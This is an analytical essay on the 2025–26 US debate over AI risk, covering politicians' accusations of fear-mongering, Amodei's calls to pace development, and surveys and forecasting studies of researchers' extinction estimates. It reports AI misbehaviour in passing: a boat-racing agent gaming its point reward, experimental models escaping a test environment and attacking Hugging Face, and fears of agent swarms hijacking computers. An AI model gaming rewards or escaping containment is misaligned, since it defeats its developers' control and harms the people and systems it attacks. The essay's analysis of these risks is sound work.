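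Clark gave reasons for his fear, though his image invites readers to treat it as a mood. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, and don't fully understand the result. Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as if it knew it was a tool. AI was already writing parts of the software used to build its successors. His best example dated from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling a spot where it could hit the same high-score barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. Its designers wanted it to race but had rewarded it for points, which is the kind of mistake Russell had warned about.

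Clark called himself an optimist and fit his own definition of one, someone who thinks people can build human-level AI, perhaps soon. Technology pessimists, he said, think it is impossible. He was also optimistic, though not certain, that developers could make AI work for people, and he said he was "deeply afraid". He asked only that the public force AI companies to publish data on jobs, children's safety and mental health, and systems that do not behave as intended.

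The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's "AI czar", responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when some or all of the firms in an industry shape rules for their own benefit. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

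Sacks's post followed a fight over state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July. Two weeks before the post, California enacted SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the frustration had been building for months.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei published a rebuttal in which he agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman also defended the company. Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so he was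 unlikely to change minds in the White House.

One passage in Clark's talk gives Sacks some support. Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that there would surely be a crisis, and that people should have policy ideas ready for it. A suspicious reader could call that a plan to use fear. But capture also requires rules that favour the company, and SB 53 and the disclosure Clark was asking for are aimed mainly at companies like his own. Sacks had a better point about the number of state laws, since a small company without a legal department would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. The administration acted on that point in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

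### Ten days in September

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Gary Marcus responded to a television interview Coxon gave. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, attributes the latest alarm to Coxon's and Hubinger's statements.

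Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also addressed the harm that delay could do, which Andreessen had accused people who want to slow AI of ignoring. He said that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

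He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of AI agents could do together. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his fear that in six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This falls far short of extinction, but it is specific, and it has a time frame in which people can watch for warning signs. Downes doubted that the proposed measures matched the danger. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* lists them as an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and coordinated international limits. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of two rival companies, both responded favourably.

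AI shares fell on Monday 14 September, and Trump wrote six posts about AI on his social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes the best known, in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He said this idea was even wilder than the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and their efforts a "SICK conspiracy", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

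Trump also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observes that Trump had long opposed slowing AI but now took the issue more personally. Trump's comparisons amount to a false-alarm argument based on examples he chose himself. He gave no reason why an AI system could not do what Amodei described.

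Vance spoke to reporters the same day and was more careful. He said AI had obvious risks and the administration was concerned. But he said it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that this seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) points out that he named no company and did not explain what the companies hoped to gain. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules and the United States to stay ahead of China.

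By 16 September Vance had a better argument. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports that he criticised developers for demanding global rules while still building the thing they say is dangerous. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, dismissed it as a half-sceptical act that other Republicans could copy.

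Whatever Vance's purpose, the objection is a good one, and Coxon had made much the same complaint from inside the industry. But it is not evidence against the danger, since there is no reason to tell someone to stop building a monster that cannot exist. Anthropic answers that a pause by one company alone would only change which company leads. If so, a company that feared the race would keep building AI and ask for rules that bind everyone. A company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up would do the same, so asking for such rules does not by itself show which kind of company Anthropic is.

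### The comparison with Covid

On 15 September, *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), published by the conservative website The Patriot Post, said that the country needed a pause on the panic, not on AI. Nine days later, Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) also made the comparison with Covid. By 2 October, Vance had likened the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to the authorities' response to the pandemic, according to *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

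Covid is a poor example of a false alarm, because the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years. Some of the worst early mistakes were reassurances, such as Trump's prediction in February 2020 that American cases would soon be close to zero.

The comparison with the pandemic works better as a warning about remedies. Some American schools stayed closed for a year or more, officials stated uncertain things as settled, and critics of the measures struggled to be heard. Someone who remembers this may reasonably ask when an emergency rule about AI would end and who could challenge it. But unlike a lockdown, which restricts everybody, a rule on the pace of AI development would restrict a small number of very rich companies.

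### From mood to motive

Over nineteen months, the accusation had changed from hand-wringing, which implies sincere worry, to fear-mongering, which does not, and to running a hoax, which implies knowing that the story is false. Basu reports that Sacks had also spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and that he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation.

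A critic cannot fairly accuse someone such as Amodei of both lying about the danger of AI and being anxious by temperament, because the first accusation implies that he doesn't believe his warnings and the second implies that he does. Accusing someone of a bad motive is more serious than calling them gloomy, but it is also easier to check against financial records, dates and documents. People who believe the accusation of lying may stop looking at the evidence about AI, because they will assume that a hoaxer's evidence is part of the hoax.

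Trump's and Vance's accounts of the companies' motives also conflict. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is good evidence that their leaders are frightened. For Vance's Trojan horse claim to hold, the companies would have to gain secretly from the rules. The two accounts can be reconciled if the companies expect weak rules that sound strict, but neither man said so. Sacks and his co-hosts had a more specific theory, tying the warnings to the election season and to competition from open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. These models undercut companies that charge for access, so those companies might well like to see them banned.

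Franzen, a technology journalist who always votes for Democrats, agreed with Trump about extinction but gave two arguments that readers can assess without knowing anything about Amodei's motives or character. Franzen thinks that any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AI systems to help them fight back. Franzen worries much more about humans using AI against one another. The first argument is weak if intelligence and goals are separate, as Pinker and Russell both hold, and the second depends on whether the friendly systems would be as capable as the hostile one.

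### Doom as a sales pitch

Critics on the left had their own version of the claim about motives. They argued that talk of doom is advertising, because customers may conclude that a product that might kill everyone is powerful enough to do routine work such as accounting. The Marxist writer Richard Seymour has argued along these lines in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*.

The usual term for this is "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Vinsel was writing about critics outside the industry. For example, a company boasts that its advertising can control what people want, and a critic believes the boast and attacks the company for controlling people's minds. Advertisers take the attack as confirmation that the product works, and nobody checks whether it does. In AI, the sellers make the alarming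 claims themselves, which strengthens the suspicion.

Ball's essay in *Prospect* is subtler than most. He thinks the AI companies have come to believe a myth they spent years promoting, of brilliant men who make machines beyond ordinary understanding, and he does not accuse them of lying. He says journalists then treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities without asking where their ideas came from. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and says the real answer to the warnings is about how they are framed, not the probabilities.

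Ball is right that building a technology does not make someone a reliable forecaster of its effects on the world. But his claim that the industry imposed the story does not fit the history he gives. He traces the warnings back through Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom (in his 2014 book), and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom sells AI. He also sets aside the probabilities, which are what a worried reader most wants to know.

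The advertising theory also predicts that warnings should please investors. In September 2026 they displeased investors instead, and share prices fell. This mattered to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its own shares. The fall does not rule out a milder version of the theory, in which talk of danger puts off some investors but still impresses business customers.

Another left-wing suspicion is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Legislators have limited time, however, so talk of extinction could still crowd out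 other topics in Congress.

### Testing the motives

On 15 October Alexander answered the hype, distraction and capture theories together, calling all of them clearly false. He pointed to worried academics and to company leaders who had given early warnings, and argued that the alleged plots would be very stupid. Most of his evidence consists of people who gained nothing or lost money by giving warnings.

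| Person | Stated view of the danger | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Joined a long debate in October 2013 about strategy for reducing the risk | Did not yet work in technology |
| Paul Christiano | 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI | Left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% chance that AI destroys humanity | Left Google in 2023 to speak about it |
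| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% chance that AI kills everyone | Risked some $2 million by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI |
| Jacob Coxon | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | Probably gave up millions in Anthropic shares |
| Yann LeCun | Not worried | Runs an AI company worth $3 billion |

Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who has also turned to campaigning about the danger. Critics can question the motives of people who reassure, such as LeCun, as well as those of people who warn. Neither LeCun's stake nor Coxon's sacrifice determines whether their views are correct.

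In a 2017 podcast, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that organisations developing AI would end up in a race and said he hoped they could be made to cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money. The 2026 call to pace the frontier therefore repeats what Amodei wanted nine years earlier, when slowing the race would have brought him no advantage over rivals. Altman also expressed fear of AI before his company existed, writing on his blog in February 2015, ten months before the founding of OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

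Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the companies invented the fear to make money, but it is limited as evidence for anything more. Resignations, for example, are easy to overrate. If one AI employee in a thousand would quit in alarm even if there were no danger, a company with 3,000 staff would produce about three such resignations, and reporters would cover every one. Resignations would be stronger evidence if the people who know the systems best left more often than that, but nobody has published a careful count.

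Amodei's belief in the danger of AI predates Anthropic, but the company may also help sustain it. Anthropic attracts staff, customers and money partly because of its reputation for taking the danger seriously, so a leader who stopped believing in the danger would have something to lose by saying so. This does not make Amodei insincere, but it makes his sincerity in 2013 weaker evidence of what he would notice, or allow himself to notice, in 2026.

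### Sincere and profitable

Alexander's case is also compatible with sincere people profiting from a warning, so one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. The company was about to sell shares, had just made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Quartz had called Amodei's January essay on the risks of AI a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment.

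Whether Amodei profits depends on the rule. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on some measure of ability, its closest rival scores 90, and both gain 20 points a year. The rival is six months behind. A rule that halves everyone's pace keeps the gap at 10 points but puts the rival a year behind. A rule that caps ability at 110 lets the rival catch up, because the leader reaches the cap first and has to stop. An official who wanted to test Amodei's motives could ask him which rule he would accept.

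Compliance costs can also favor large firms. A $20 million audit would take 20 percent of revenue at a company earning $100 million a year, but 0.04 percent at one earning $50 billion. A rule can avoid this by exempting small firms, as SB 53 largely does, and leaving out the exemption would be a sign of regulatory capture.

Karpf and Vance both doubt the AI companies' motives but draw opposite conclusions. Vance used that doubt to urge caution about regulation, and the R Street Institute had welcomed his Paris speech as a case for letting developers go ahead without asking permission. Karpf thinks that if the companies cannot be trusted, they should not police themselves, and that public regulation should take power away from Amodei. Doubt about a company's motives is a reason to keep it from writing the rules, but it does not justify having no rules.

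Little federal policy had followed by early December 2026. In mid-September Democrats called on Congress to act, but Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, and AFP described Congress as deadlocked. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was still proposing principles for a law and listing steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out the five principles. Companies would have to assess their systems' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The law would also limit how fast AI improves itself and pace the most advanced development in general.

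None of the five is the ban on downloadable models that one would expect from the open-source theory, though heavy auditing could burden the people who release them. The limit on self-improvement would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone, since its AI already writes most of its code. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, complained instead that Amodei feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

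## Are people who fear AI pessimists?

By the autumn of 2026 the White House had gone from calling people who fear AI timid to calling them dishonest. The older accusation, that they are gloomy, is easier to test, because researchers have asked thousands of people what they expect from AI. If gloom explains the fear, people who think AI could destroy humanity should also expect the worst from it in other ways, and hopeful people should mostly be unafraid.

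### Hope and fear in the same people

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, gives the 2023 results. The respondents to that survey had published in the previous year at one of five conferences or in one journal. The best-known question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

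AI Impacts also asked respondents to spread their probability over long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Some 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, which means that about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw such a risk. Of the net pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

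These answers don't fit the simplest version of the charge, that fear of AI is just a gloomy mood. Someone who puts the chance of good outcomes at 70 percent, mixed ones at 20 and bad ones at 10 is optimistic by ordinary standards, but still thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone.

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey only in September 2026. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similar loss of power, compared with 38 to 51 percent in 2023, depending on the question. Alexander adds that 72 percent wanted more priority for AI safety research, up from 70 percent in 2023. He guesses that current numbers would be higher, which is plausible, since the respondents answered two years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and could not have been reacting to the events of 2026.

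Staff at AI companies also combine hope with fear. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them signed in July, says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but warns of a real risk that it will improve faster than people can understand or control it. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. In a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing development but not stopping it.

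Headlines still tend to present optimism and fear as opposites. RealClearPolitics' *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (December 2026) linked to an essay by Eric Levitz in Vox, and its headline omits the third of researchers who are both optimistic and fearful.

The surveys do less to weaken the comparison with religious prophecy. Millenarians expect both catastrophe and paradise, so a critic such as Thelot could say that giving weight to both extremes fits the theory. The reply is that giving an outcome a 5 percent chance is very different from prophesying it. Most of these researchers think neither paradise nor extinction is certain, and believers in Revelation don't usually put a probability on its prophecies.

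### Who answered, and what they were asked

Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in the survey reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024). When Grace shared the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. In response to a related objection, that unworried people gave up partway, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the last page. This rules out much bias from people dropping out, but not bias from people who never started.

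If everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the risk at zero, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance would fall from between 38 and 51 percent of respondents to between 6 and 8 percent of everyone invited. The true share is almost certainly higher, because busy people ignore surveys for many reasons. Still, the survey shows only that a substantial number of researchers hold this view, not that half of the field does.

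The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking for the probability of extinction encourages alarm. AI Impacts says that it asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers, with medians of 5 percent on three versions and 10 percent on the other. But the version with the 10 percent median asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, which is one of several ways AI could cause it. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. Still, Pinker had said in 2018 that details which make a disaster easier to picture also make it seem more probable, and this looks like an example.

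Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a more open question about what worried them most. Only 3 percent named a threat to human existence, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent other misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs.

The two surveys can both be accurate. Someone may think extinction has a 5 percent chance and misinformation a 100 percent chance, and name misinformation as the bigger worry. But a 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected 400 million deaths, so a person who took that estimate seriously would probably mention extinction. Many researchers probably give a figure for extinction when asked and otherwise seldom think about it. This makes the figures weaker evidence of danger, but it does more to weaken the claim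 that they come from a pessimistic mood, since people who dread extinction would bring it up without being asked.

Researchers' policy views were mixed in 2023. According to The Decoder's *survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, 27 percent thought the pace of AI was about right, roughly equal shares wanted it slower and faster, and three times as many wanted progress to be "much faster" as "much slower". They may have changed their minds since. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A different sample or question could account for some of the difference. If the change is real, temperament can't explain it, because a profession's temperament doesn't change in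 three years.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock studies prediction, recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. Eleven were concerned about it, most of them specialists in AI or existential risk. The other eleven were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, wrote down forecasts, and argued with each other. The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

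| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's forecast fell by 5 percentage points, while the sceptics' hardly changed. Odds give a fairer comparison. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. Each group moved a little towards the other, by about the same proportion. But the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics' at the end, down from more than 300 times at the start.

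When the institute looked for reasons, it found some evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to understand each other, and little sign that they disagreed about what would happen before 2030. The best question it found for that period was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and even learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. The groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to have time to adapt. They also thought that an extraordinary claim like human extinction needs extraordinary evidence. The concerned group replied that building something more intelligent than humans is already an extraordinary act, and that people who call it safe should have to show why.

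One result counts strongly against the idea that sceptics are simply more cheerful. When the institute asked about the next thousand years instead, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extremely bad outcomes was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent, so most of the disagreement was about when such outcomes might happen. People who believed in a secure and improving future would not have said 30 percent.

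The study doesn't entirely clear the concerned group of pessimism, because the institute also found moderate evidence that the two sides had different outlooks on matters beyond AI. The study included 22 people chosen for their opinions, so the institute couldn't tell whether those outlooks caused the forecasts or how common they are.

AI has since progressed faster than some sceptics assumed. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, and only company leaders expected slightly too much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics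 by 2040. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved within a year. Underestimating the speed of progress does not make the sceptics wrong about extinction, but their low estimate of that risk depended partly on AI developing slowly enough for people to adapt, so they have reason to raise it.

### What worried people have in common

Surveys have tested some other explanations. In a 2025 study, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published on it, and 111 answered. The respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to Russell's argument about the off switch. The least concerned people were also the least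 familiar with such ideas.

The finding may mean that people worry once they learn the arguments, and Field recommends explaining the basic concepts better. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the sample included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from work. The finding does show that many sceptics had never met the central argument, so they hadn't rejected it. Readers of the Pinker–Aaronson debate had suspected that Pinker hadn't met it either.

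Tech Brew (2025) also reported that, in the University College London survey, researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. So belief in very powerful AI, which the argument for existential risk requires, goes more often with optimism than with pessimism.

Psychologists have found that personality plays some part in people's general attitudes to AI. Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues reported in 2024 that agreeable people had more positive attitudes and people prone to conspiracy beliefs had more negative ones. Someone defending the mood diagnosis could cite this finding. But general attitudes to AI cover chatbots, job losses and surveillance, and a person can dislike all three without expecting extinction, as Gary Marcus's views show.

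Researchers could test directly whether fear of AI reflects general pessimism by giving the same people a standard optimism questionnaire, the extinction question, and questions about unrelated matters such as crime, the economy and their own health. If it does, those with the highest estimates of extinction from AI should be the most pessimistic on the other questions. The AI Impacts survey asked only about AI. Its answers are also biased toward the pessimism explanation, because probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so anyone who raises the probability of extinction must lower that of a better outcome. Even so, respondents often expressed both hope and fear.

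Leaders in AI safety give higher estimates. Fifty-nine people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median among AI researchers in general, but the median respondent still thought humanity would probably avoid both outcomes. Selection explains some of the gap, because people who think the risk is 1 percent seldom make it their career. Cardiologists may likewise worry more than most people about heart disease, both because of selection and because they know more about it.

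### A Western mood?

Some critics attribute the fear to culture rather than to individuals. They say that rich Western countries have lost confidence in the future, and point out that people in Asia are much happier about AI.

International polls seem to support this. Ipsos asks people in many countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the technology, reported the 2024 answers in its 2025 edition:

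| Country | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Canada | 40% |
| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

The gap is large, but these attitudes are not fixed by national character. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who saw more benefits rose by ten points in both Germany and France.

The question is about products, though. Someone thinking about translation, navigation and medical scans can say yes while believing that a later, much more capable system might kill everyone. People do hold both opinions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Fifty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Of those who had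 used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone may also think AI products do more harm than good, because they spread lies or threaten jobs, without fearing extinction.

The 53 percent figure also needs some caution, because few people who really expected to die would go on as before. SmarterArticles is about this contrast. People who answer "somewhat likely" to a stranger's question may be expressing general unease more than making a forecast. In that sense, the diagnosis of fear as a mood fits the public better than the specialists, who can usually say how a catastrophe would happen.

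The theory that fear of AI reflects national pessimism is better tested on China's scientists than on its consumers. Some of the most eminent have given the same warnings as their Western colleagues. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua University professor and former president of the search company Baidu, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, joined Zhang, Hinton, Bengio and Russell in a statement from a meeting in Beijing. They warned that the risks could be catastrophic or even existential, and set out "red lines". For example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should take actions that unduly increase its own power. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence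 until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

Chinese officials have expressed a milder version of the fear. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He was talking about a country that wants to go fast, which does not suggest a belief in cultural decline.

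A critic could answer that these scientists picked up the fear from Western colleagues, whom they meet regularly. Some of them may have first heard the argument that way. But if it can persuade a Tsinghua professor in a country where 83 percent of people like AI products, its persuasiveness doesn't depend on a mood peculiar to the West.

Language models' answers also give the national theory little support. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked hundreds of language models AI Impacts' extinction question. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, with odds about 1.25 times as high, which would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 12. This tells us very little about Chinese opinion, since the models learn from overlapping collections of text, much of it in English. But if Chinese culture made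 people confident and that confidence shaped the models, the Chinese models should have given lower estimates.

Nationality does affect some forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take about 74. The difference could well be cultural, but it concerns how soon AI will become powerful, and on that question the Asian researchers were closer to the people who now warn about AI.

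### The worldview argument

Some critics make a milder and better claim, that the two sides disagree because they see the world differently, not because of temperament or evidence. Sigal Samuel argued this in Vox in September 2025, in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, which discusses the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and Soares told Samuel it was above 95 percent.

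While reading the book, Samuel found its arguments compelling. Then the opposing view, that AI is a normal technology like electricity and society can adapt to it, seemed compelling too. Samuel compares the experience to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, could usually hold an argument and its rival side by side and decide which was stronger, but couldn't do so here. Samuel's explanation is that each side has a worldview whose assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence support one another, which makes a faulty part hard to notice from outside.

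This is consistent with the forecasters barely changing their estimates after eight weeks of argument. Murphy and colleagues found something similar in their larger panel, where disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The middle 90 percent of language models' estimates of the risk ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, while those of AI researchers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, even though the researchers have read much the same papers. The models' closer agreement may not make their estimates more reliable, because companies train them on much the same material, in similar ways, and sometimes on other models' output.

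Evidence can still change minds when worldviews differ, because in Bayesian terms a worldview acts as a starting probability. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1 percent probability that AI is dangerous, a worried person starts at 25 percent, and both agree that a new finding is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The sceptic moves to about 0.5 percent and the worried person to about 63 percent. They interpret the evidence identically but end up further apart in percentage points. After four independent findings of that strength, though, the sceptic would be at 38 percent. If neither of them changes at all after strong evidence, they are making the mistake that Samuel describes.

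The title of Samuel's essay mentions only one side, but its text also treats the belief that AI is a normal technology as a worldview, as consistency requires. The assumption that society will have time to adapt depends on which past technologies are chosen as precedents, and the assumption that AI is like a new species is selective in the same way. Sceptics also have a history that could explain their caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how academic AI researchers got a bad reputation for overpromising, which contributed to the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. Afterwards they learned to value rigorous present results and avoid predictions. A debunker could therefore say that professors dismiss superintelligence because their teachers were embarrassed in the 1980s. That would be as unfair as saying that Yudkowsky fears it because he is anxious,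 though the story about the professors is better documented. The same essay notes that it is now hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't soon be able to do, so evidence has been weakening their caution.

### Could anything prove them wrong?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and mainly objects to its method. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences and will kill everyone once it can. They say the mostly good behavior of present systems proves little, since developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could also suspect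 a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

They also say that the theory predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares then declared it had been compatible with these facts all along. They call this closer to theology than to science. But unlike Andreessen, they say it would be unfair to dismiss the book by calling its authors religious leaders, and they address its arguments.

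Barnett and colleagues make two points about how AI learns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced humans who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution works only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. One can predict that a child raised where everyone thinks lending at interest is wrong will think so too. The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, since children also learn to hide things from their parents.

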